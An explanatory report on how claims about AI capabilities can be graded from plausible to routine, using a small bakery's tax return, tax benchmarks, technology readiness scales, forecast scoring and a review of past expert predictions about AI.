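# From plausible to established AI capabilities: the evidence and the record of predictions

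## What it means for an AI capability to be plausible, demonstrated, established or routine

An AI capability is something an artificial intelligence system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in a computer program. Companies, researchers and governments often make claims about capabilities, and the support for those claims varies widely. Sometimes an expert has argued that a system should be able to do a task. Sometimes a developer has shown it succeeding once. In other cases, testers have run the system on hundreds of examples and counted the failures, or thousands of people already depend on it at work. In ordinary speech, people describe all of these cases as "AI can do X", which is of little help to someone deciding whether to buy the system, regulate it or retrain for a different job.

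A model is a trained computer program that takes an input, such as a text or an image, and produces an output. An agent is a model that acts in several steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems.

Researchers have no agreed definition of "capability". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring a model's average performance, over many questions and many ways of asking them, to stay well above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern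 of performance across groups of similar test items, so a single failure proves little. Under either of these stricter definitions, one impressive success would not count as a capability.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the trouble with AI testing to this vagueness. They argue that evaluators treat a benchmark score as a direct measurement, when it is an inference that depends on an unstated theory of what being capable means. Most evaluators average the answers, which assumes that every question is equally informative. Others use item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. This method can give different ability estimates to two models with the same share of correct answers.

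### Four statuses and one tax return

Given that disagreement, this report uses its own working definitions of the four statuses. A capability is *plausible* when argument or analogy supports it but nobody has yet shown it. It is *demonstrated* when an AI system has done the thing at least once under known conditions. It is *established* when a system does it at a measured success rate on a stated class of tasks, with results that others can check. It is *routine* when it is established and people use it in ordinary work without specialist set-up and without redoing the work to check it.

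Imagine a bakery with six employees, and the claim that an AI system can prepare its annual tax return.

The bakery's accountant has seen a chatbot explain the rules on depreciation, read photographed receipts and fill in a spreadsheet. A tax return needs all of those skills, so she argues that AI could soon do the whole job. Her argument is reasonable, and it makes the capability plausible. But she has only seen the skills separately, and she doesn't know whether AI can combine them reliably over a full year of accounts, where a purchase put in the wrong category in March leads to a wrong total on the final form.

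Then a software company gives an agent the bakery's bank records and receipts. The agent produces a return, and the accountant checks every line and finds no mistake. The capability is now demonstrated. The job is not beyond AI in principle, but we still don't know how often the agent would succeed. The company may have made eight attempts and shown the best one (researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k). It may have tidied the receipts first, or the bakery's return may be easier than most.

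Next, an independent group collects the records of 200 firms with fewer than ten employees, asks accountants to agree on the correct returns, and runs the agent once on each firm. The agent gets 170 returns completely right, or 85%. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar firms probably lies between about 80% and 90%. A second group repeats the test and gets much the same answer, so the capability is established. It would be just as established if both groups had found a rate of 30%, because the term refers to how reliably the success rate has been measured. The bakery's owner now knows the odds, but she can't tell whether her own return is one of the bad ones. If the agent gives no warning when it goes wrong, somebody has to check every return. The test also doesn't measure how well the agent handles firms with foreign owners or next year's tax law.

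The capability becomes routine when owners like her upload their records, answer the agent's questions and file the result, without a consultant to set it up or an accountant to redo the return. Routine use produces new evidence, such as corrections from the tax office and complaints from customers, but some errors will stay hidden because an auditor may not find them for years. If thousands of owners file whatever the agent produces and nobody has measured its error rate, the capability is not routine in the sense defined here.

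That makes figures on AI use hard to interpret. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports on a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of nearly 70,000 adults. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% of people use it daily for work. This suggests that far more people have tried AI than have built their work around it. The figures don't show which tasks people hand over or how much of the output they redo.

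### What a complete claim contains

A claim that "AI can do X" is incomplete without the tasks, the success rate, the conditions, the cost and the amount of human help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list, based on a study of how numerous evaluations were designed. The list includes the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, the limit on computing, the metric and the baseline for comparison. A buyer would also want to know the price and the hours of human work.

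A real tax test shows how much depends on these details. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, from a laboratory at Columbia University, is a benchmark of 55 invented US taxpayers. (They are individuals, so it covers an easier or at least a different job from the bakery's.) The agent receives some of the facts, a collection of official guidance and an empty workbook. It has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. Each case has a limit of 30 minutes. DAPLab tested nine models and scored them in three ways:

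| What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|
| Share of key fields that are correct | 91.9% |
| Final outcome of the return is correct | 81.8% |
| Every key field in the return is correct | 64.0% |

Two people can disagree about whether AI can do taxes without either having a fact wrong, because the optimist may be thinking of the 91.9% and the sceptic of the 64.0%. The sceptic's number is the better guide to whether AI can file a return without review. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also has a lenient score that allows errors of up to $5 on a line, but it treats the strict score as the one that matters because the US tax authority expects returns to be entirely correct. The optimist has a point if the AI is producing a first draft that an accountant will review.

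People could agree on a success rate and still disagree about which tasks it should apply to. DAPLab found that strong models' remaining errors are concentrated in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model that got the most tax returns entirely right, had an error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses that was 5.2 times its average. A taxpayer with large hospital bills and a taxpayer with one salary would have good reason to judge the same system differently.

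A model's score also depends on how it is tested. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to official tax documents raised its share of perfect tax returns by 7.3 percentage points. So a low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls abilities that prompting or steering can bring out "latent", and those that need further training "absent". Jo and Wilson add that the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text can each push scores systematically up or down. Averaging more answers under the same set-up won't remove this error.

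The human help an agent needs also matters, and it is easy to leave out because it often happens after the test ends. Say an accountant needs five hours to do the bakery's return alone. If checking the agent's version takes one hour, the agent saves her four. But if she has to trace every figure back to a receipt, checking may take all five hours, and the agent saves her no time even though its success rate is still 85%.

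A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Systems can also score close together well before that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts performance at 60% to 90% on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with as little as 3 percentage points between the top 15 models. An error rate of 10% to 40% certainly matters, even if the choice between those models may make little difference. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence, since Bengio and colleagues find that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap".

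### Two ways to be wrong

People can credit a capability too early, usually by mistaking a demonstration for an established success rate. They can also deny it for too long, often by asking for harder proof each time someone provides what they last asked for. Writing out the complete claim in advance guards against both errors, because everyone then knows what would count as proof.

The two errors harm different people. If the bakery's owner trusts the agent too early, she owes the unpaid tax and perhaps a penalty, while the software company keeps its fee. If she still distrusts it years after it has become reliable, she pays an accountant for work the agent could have done for less. The accountant may lose more if she makes the same mistake and keeps training for a service that clients will soon stop buying.

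When a capability is dangerous, underestimating it can do more harm than overestimating it. If a hospital wrongly believes that AI agents can't break into its network, it puts at risk patients who had no say in the decision, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some money on security. Governments face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. Several developers chose to act early in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

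### Scoring a forecast

People who have to act before the evidence is complete need a way to express doubt and later check how good their judgement was. A probability forecast allows both by stating how likely it is that a checkable event will happen by a certain date. "There is an 80% chance that by the end of 2027 an agent will get 95% of the tax returns in this test completely right" is a probability forecast, but "AI will soon do small firms' taxes" is not, because it gives no probability, date or test.

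A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that roughly 70% of the things given a 70% chance come true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of each forecast. Take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. For a forecast of 80%:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
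- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which makes a handy point of comparison. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both possible outcomes, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large.)

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a person can tell which claims will come true. If 30% of a certain kind of AI claim come true, a person who gives every one of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score does reward telling the claims apart, but it treats excessive confidence and excessive doubt as equally bad, which they clearly aren't for the hospital.

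### Two existing scales

Engineers have graded the maturity of technology for decades. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines nine levels. At level 2, somebody has identified a practical but still speculative use. Level 4 requires the main components to work in a laboratory, level 7 requires a prototype in its operational environment, and level 9 requires success in an actual mission. The lowest levels correspond roughly to "plausible" and the highest to "routine".

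The readiness scale doesn't include a success rate. This matters more for AI than for a valve, which behaves much the same way every time. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) explain in *RAIL* that AI systems depend on their data, behave partly at random and can get worse without warning when conditions change. The scale also doesn't account for how general a technology is. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) found in *AI Watch* that narrow AI technologies could reach high levels while more general ones could not, so a readiness level means little unless it specifies how general the technology has to be. A tax agent might be at level 9 for people with a single salary but at level 4 for small firms.

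Later versions fix some of this. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) rates a system only as ready as its least ready part, so an unreliable receipt reader would limit the whole tax agent's level. Vasquez and colleagues lower a system's level if, for example, the legal right to use its data is unclear, and they reserve level 9 for systems whose operators watch for declining performance. But they still rank systems mainly by where the evidence comes from (laboratory, realistic trial or actual operation) and deliberately not by reported performance, so a level 7 rating doesn't show how many returns a tax agent gets wrong.

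The OECD AI Capability Indicators rate AI against human abilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to build the scales, which run from level 1, for problems that AI has long since solved, to level 5, for every aspect of the human ability. To earn a level, a system must show most of that level's features consistently and reliably, so a single demonstration is not enough. Where no suitable test exists, experts use their own judgement. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3. It puts social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence at level 2.

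These ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024, before the agents of 2025 and 2026, and the OECD planned a first update for early 2026. They are also hard to apply to a particular job. On the OECD problem-solving scale, a level 2 system can handle a problem stated in a field's conventional terms, and a level 3 system can handle one described in everyday language. This distinction matters for the bakery, whose owner has a box of receipts rather than a neat ledger. But a tax return also requires language and knowledge, and there is no rule for combining the three levels into a probability that the return will be correct. A rating also may not describe the system a buyer has in mind. The OECD rates creativity at 3 partly because of AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, but puts typical language models at 2.

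The indicators also leave out cost and human help, and they can't show whether anyone will use a system. In a working paper that maps the indicators to occupations, the OECD cautions that the actual effects on jobs will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

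## Arguments and public predictions by individual experts

Before anyone has built or tested a system for a job, the only evidence that AI will do the job is an argument. The bakery's accountant made one when she inferred from a chatbot's separate skills that it could complete a whole tax return. Experts who know far more about computers have reasoned in much the same way since the 1950s. Many of them dated their predictions, so we can check whether they were right.

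### Arguments that a capability is near

The most common argument is that success on one task means success on another will follow. Sebastian Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a version of this argument in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A mathematical proof can take days of consistent reasoning, and one mistake anywhere ruins it. Bubeck argues that a model able to write long proofs must therefore be able to find and fix its own errors. OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics, so he expects progress in other sciences too.

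Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's best-known critics, rejects this inference. He wrote on X that there is no evidence that success on easily checked mathematical problems carries over to everything else, and that outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

Whether AI success at one task predicts success at another depends largely on why the first succeeded and whether the same reason applies to the second. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. The arithmetic in a tax return is also right or wrong, but whether a bakery's new van counts as a business expense depends on how the owner uses it, and a wrong answer may go uncorrected for years. Success in mathematics is therefore decent evidence that an AI agent will get the arithmetic right, but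 much weaker evidence that it will classify the van correctly.

People have long been too quick to treat plausible AI capabilities as established. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quotes a warning from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel about machine translation. Researchers in the 1950s had quickly built programs that looked up words in an electronic dictionary, and many of them felt that a working translator was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion. He wrote that they had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard. One of his examples was a child who finds his toy box inside the pen. A translator has to know that this is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens.

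Bar-Hillel called the mistake the *first-step fallacy*. Dreyfus later defined it as the claim that researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

The warning is sound, but it only shows that an early success doesn't guarantee the final one, which may still come, perhaps by another route. Machine translation eventually worked after researchers replaced dictionaries and hand-written rules with neural networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus allowed for this in his alchemy metaphor, noting that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after giving up the alchemists' methods. Bar-Hillel's argument is also more useful than the monkey analogy because he named a specific obstacle,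 knowledge about the world, that later researchers could test for.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies, starting with the first-step fallacy. The second, according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is the belief that tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and that tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines. The opposite is often true. An accountant finds depreciation rules difficult but reads a crumpled receipt without thinking, while early computers could apply the rules but couldn't read the receipt. Mitchell's modern example is the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, now or in the near future. She thinks he vastly underestimated how much unconscious work such a task involves.

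Her third fallacy is the "wishful mnemonic", a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that programmers named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applies this criticism to benchmarks. When machines beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, news outlets ran headlines saying that AI had outperformed people at understanding language. The test covered only a narrow version of that ability, and models could often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

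The last of Mitchell's fallacies, that intelligence is all in the brain, concerns a separate argument for optimism. People can do B and a brain is a physical object, so some physical object can do B. This is a good answer to the claim that B is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show when a machine might do B, or that a digital computer running today's methods could.

People usually predict when AI will match humans by comparing computer hardware with the brain. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought human-level understanding of documents would probably need trillions of connections. The largest networks at the time had billions, but he was sure engineers would build hardware that could support trillions. She also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain,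 given the right software. Carlsmith adds that this software may be very hard to create, and it could account for nearly all the difficulty.

Mitchell herself objects that human thought depends on having a body and emotions. These may well matter for robotics or nursing, but they have turned out to matter less for mathematics, where AI systems without bodies produced major results in 2026.

### Multiplying the steps

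A sceptic will often reply to an optimistic argument by counting everything that has to go right. Suppose the accountant lists six abilities that an agent needs by the end of 2027. It must read the receipts, match them to bank records, categorise each purchase, apply the depreciation rules, notice which facts are missing and fill in the form. She thinks each is 80% likely. If the six are independent, meaning that news about one tells her nothing about the others, the chance of getting all of them is

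0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

So the story has only a 26% chance of coming true, even though each step is likely. Multiplying the probabilities is a useful check on arguments like the accountant's, because each step sounds convincing and people rarely do the calculation.

But the six abilities probably aren't independent. They all depend on how fast AI models in general improve. Let's say there is a two-thirds chance of fast progress, in which case each ability has a 95% chance of arriving in time, and a one-third chance of slow progress, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each ability is still 80% likely overall:

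(⅔ × 0.95) + (⅓ × 0.5) = 0.80

The chance of getting all six, however, is now

(⅔ × 0.95⁶) + (⅓ × 0.5⁶) = 0.50

The accountant's estimate for each ability hasn't changed, but the probability that all of them arrive has almost doubled. If the abilities always arrive together or not at all, it is 80%. Dependence can also push it below 26%, for example if the abilities compete for the same research budget. She should estimate the probability of each step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. In the example with fast and slow progress, the sixth ability is about 94% likely once the other five have arrived.

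The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting the same job into twelve steps without adjusting the 80% estimate for each gives 7%. The multiplication also ignores alternative routes, such as an agent downloading invoices directly from suppliers instead of reading crumpled receipts.

An AI's chance of completing a long task depends heavily on whether it can correct its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake, which would appear to rule out long proofs if mistakes were permanent. But suppose that, in the earlier example of six steps at 80%, the agent notices each failure and tries once more with the same odds. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and the whole chain 78% of the time. This is why Bubeck puts so much weight on models correcting themselves. It also explains why a purchase in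 the wrong category is a particular problem in a tax return, since nothing alerts the agent to try again.

### Arguments that a capability is far off or impossible

Dreyfus's 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, became the most famous early case against AI. He argued that people process information in three ways that digital computers can't: keeping countless possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness, telling the essential from the incidental, and tolerating ambiguity.

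His example of the first was betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod matters, or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that checked only a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. This is a version of what AI researchers call the problem of common sense.

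Dreyfus thought the prospects were poor even in chess, with its fixed rules. He argued that a program must judge whether a piece is in danger, which depends on who is ahead and who is attacking, and that these judgements depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the moment requires. Dreyfus expected a program either to use a crude definition and play crudely, or to keep cycling through these judgements without settling them. He concluded that "the boundary is near".

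The mathematician Seymour Papert wrote a furious reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while the paper was in press. More importantly, he accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, and of drawing conclusions about all computers from the weak machines of the 1950s without asking what one a million times larger might do. He also pointed out that knowing a limit exists is of no use to anyone who can't say where it is, an objection that applies to most impossibility arguments.

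Papert was eventually proved right about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by calculating enormous numbers of positions, so a fairly crude idea of danger was good enough. Dreyfus had also classed translation and the recognition of distorted patterns as "totally intractable" for digital computers, which now do both.

Still, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge much of Dreyfus's paper astoundingly prescient. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and gave the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of language. His mistake was to infer that because the programs of the time would not succeed, no digital computer would.

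Some arguments for impossibility rest on mathematical proofs. These don't expire, but they often rule out less than people think:

- The philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. Lucas concluded that machines can't equal minds. As Armstrong and colleagues note, he assumed that a real computer program behaves like an idealised logical system, and he put no limit on what such a program can actually do.
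- The "No Free Lunch" results imply that no method outperforms all others in every possible situation. That leaves room for one that outperforms people in every situation people will ever meet.
- Papert and Marvin Minsky proved in 1969 that perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, can solve only a narrow range of problems. The proof still holds for those networks. Today's networks have many more layers, and it doesn't apply to them.

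Anyone who offers a proof of this kind should say which task it rules out, for which design, and whether people can do that task. Papert made the comparison to drawing a round square, which neither a computer nor a human can do.

Recent claims that language models can't reason, plan or do original mathematics mostly describe what current systems get wrong, so they go out of date. Mathematics is the clearest example. Bubeck recalls a conference where 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought it impossible for scaled-up language models to solve open research problems. In February 2026, Howlett concluded from a trial on ten problems that AI was not about to replace mathematicians (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Five months later, an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with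 a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The claim that language models can't do original mathematics is now false, though Howlett's narrower claim about replacing mathematicians may still be true.

The strong form of the claim about planning has fared nearly as badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that in April 2026 models reached an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. It's hard to see how a system could do that without planning in some useful sense. Models may still plan badly in unfamiliar situations, but supporting that claim requires measuring how often they fail.

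Claims about "reasoning" are harder to settle because critics often use the word to mean something other than performance. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) describes a lecture in which Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators". A model could prove any number of theorems and still be an imitator in his sense, so a buyer can't use his description to predict which jobs the model will fail at.

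Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Read narrowly, that claim could still be right. Todd attributes recent progress not only to ordinary training on more data but also to learning by trial and error, more computing time per answer, and better tools for agents. But anyone who took Marcus's claim as a forecast that progress would stall would have been badly wrong about the following 18 months.

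The observation that AI's abilities are uneven has held up best. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that, after the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to talk of superintelligence by pointing out that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Mitchell's second fallacy predicts this pattern. Her warning about brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors in situations unlike the training data, also still applies to the tax agent, which does well on most returns but has trouble with medical expenses.

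### What the experts predicted

It would be unfair to judge all this by picking the most embarrassing quotations. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more careful method. First turn the prediction into a statement that could prove false. Then look for the hidden assumptions, and ask whether it rests on a model, on a trend or only on the expert's judgement. Ignore who made it, as far as possible. (They recommend imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking that your opinion stays the same.)

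Some statements are too vague to be proved wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future". The statement includes no date or probability.

Armstrong and colleagues also explain why experts might be bad at predicting AI. Experts tend to be good at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, where they learn the next day whether it rained. Somebody predicting AI twenty years ahead gets hardly any feedback. In a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, most of them from individuals, they found no sign that experts' predictions differed from anybody else's. Over a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

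They also distinguish progress that takes steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that takes a new insight. Their example of something nobody could put a date on was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The table applies the method to some well-known predictions. "Deadline" means the latest date that fits the wording.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58: a computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 30 years late |
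| Same: a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; clearly true by 2026 |
| Same: a computer will write music critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Depends on the critics |
| Same: most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | 1967 | Missed if read literally |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965: machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
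| Altman, January 2025: the first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | First part met; second doubtful |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Met at his own company, by his account; almost certainly missed elsewhere |
| Schmidt, April 2025: AI will replace "the vast majority of programmers" | April 2026 | Missed |
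| Schmidt, mid-2025: AI will produce world-class mathematicians | Mid-2027 | Met early for results; disputed for the whole job |

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave the first four predictions in a 1957 talk that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. In an extract in Conversable Economist (2020), he bases his forecasts on the speed of research and on existing programs that designed small motors, played decent checkers and composed music. Three years after the talk, Dreyfus reports, the chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

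Whether Simon's predictions about music and psychology came true can depend on how they are read. Simon said that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so he might have claimed success immediately if one judge were enough. Most psychological theories never became programs, but many psychologists came to describe the mind as a kind of computer that takes in, stores and processes information. A generous reader could count that prediction as partly correct.

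Sources disagree about the date of his prediction on "any work". Mitchell cites a book from 1960, while Scaruffi, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, gives 1965. The prediction failed on either date, since "any work" includes plumbing and childcare, and machines still can't do either.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it after 12. He didn't specify whose code. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The forecast was almost certainly wrong for the world's code as a whole. A month after he made it, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the share at 10% to 20% even in the research programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic. For the forecast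 to hold worldwide, the rest of the software industry would have had to rise well past that level within five months. The share of code AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the work, because an engineer may decide what to build and check the result without writing any of the lines.

Altman's forecast, from his blog, contains the word "may", so almost no outcome could have proved it wrong. Companies did start using agents in 2025, mainly for programming, but it is doubtful that this "materially" changed their output. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI assistance at the end of that year, and he saw no large effect on GDP or employment even by October 2026.

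Schmidt's two forecasts, on programming and mathematics, are the most instructive because he made them together. In Special Competitive Studies Project's *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025), he predicted that within one year AI would replace most programmers and equal the best graduate students in mathematics. Todd credits him with a forecast on mathematics in July 2025. The podcast Moonshots released an interview with him that month, recorded on 5 June according to Moonshots (2025). In *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), a written summary, Schmidt describes a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years. He seems to have shared this view, saying "This math thing is going to happen" in the transcript from Moonshots (2025).

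According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast on mathematics "pure fantasy". If "world-class" refers to results, the forecast came true months before its deadline, given the problems that AI solved between May and November 2026. If it refers to everything a leading mathematician does, it is still unclear whether Schmidt was right. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) accepts that AI produces stunning results at the level of PhD researchers but maintains that models are nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. Even so, Schmidt's forecast described the following year much better than Marcus's dismissal did.

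Schmidt was wrong about programmers. AI took over a lot of programming, but most programmers still had jobs in April 2026. By March of that year, Schmidt himself was saying on the Moonshots podcast that the science for completely human-like agents didn't exist yet.

### Were company leaders only slightly early?

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who he says were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if they say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months.

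Under this rule, what the leaders predict should happen within one to three times the timescale they give. For Amodei's 90% prediction, the window runs from September 2025 to September 2026, which fits Anthropic reasonably well. For Altman's prediction about agents, it runs to the end of 2027. Schmidt doesn't run an AI laboratory, but if the rule applies to him, his prediction about programmers should come true by April 2028, which currently looks unlikely. Elon Musk's forecasts about driverless cars broke the rule years ago, as did Simon's ten-year forecast about chess, for which the window ended in 1987.

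The rule is therefore a fair summary of a short period but a poor guide to other periods. AI progressed unusually fast in those 18 months, and people who always predict fast progress will look right in a fast period. The same people would have looked wrong in the 1970s, when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. "A little" also understates the delay when a forecast takes three times as long as promised. A company that hires based on a six-month forecast would have to wait an extra year for it to come true, and a five-year forecast would not come true until the 2040s. Todd's evidence doesn't show whether the same threefold delay applies to forecasts that long.

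He deserves credit for publishing his own misses. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by December 2027. AI did so in 2026, so his Brier score on that question was 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

Most commentators are less scrupulous, so the best-remembered quotations are a biased sample. Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, collects forecasts that now look silly, such as Hinton's on radiologists. An optimist could compile a similar list of sceptics' forecasts. Schmidt could appear in either list, depending on whether the compiler chose his sentence about programmers or the one about mathematicians. Dull forecasts that proved correct, such as Todd's that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, would appear in neither.

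The effect can be large. Imagine 100 forecasts, of which 40 came true. If people remember half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they'll recall 30 failures and four successes, and conclude that experts are wrong nearly 90% of the time.

Choosing the forecasts before looking at the outcomes avoids this problem. Armstrong and colleagues did this with a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which contained many predictions for 2009. They split these into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them in random order, counting a statement as true if it came true by 2011. Of the volunteers' assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong and colleagues consider that impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead.

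Kurzweil thought he had done better, and a review he commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct. Simon also thought well of his own predictions. When a philosopher asked him in 1998 where he had published the one about chess, he replied that he regarded all four as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

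## Single demonstrations and first successes

Hubert Dreyfus lost a single game of chess to a computer, in a match Seymour Papert used to embarrass him. The loss showed that a computer could beat him, but not how often it would. A first success in any field likewise proves that something can be done, and so refutes anyone who called it impossible. But the developer may have needed one attempt or thousands, and may have picked the best result. A person may have steered the system, the answer may already have been in print, and the work may have cost more than hiring an expert.

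In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao made most of these complaints about AI's successes in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the first complaint as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce the problems their models solved but not all the ones they tried. They add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, so the date of a first success may not be when models became capable of it.

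### How the number of attempts changes the odds

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a model that succeeds 2% of the time and gets 200 tries, this gives

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.018 = 0.98

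A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, though on average it will fail 196 times. If the software company that demonstrated its tax agent to the bakery made eight attempts with an agent that gets one return in four right, it had a 90% chance of at least one perfect return.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across different tasks. A model could also average 2% by always solving two tasks in 100 and never solving the others, and it would then still solve only those two after 200 tries at each task.

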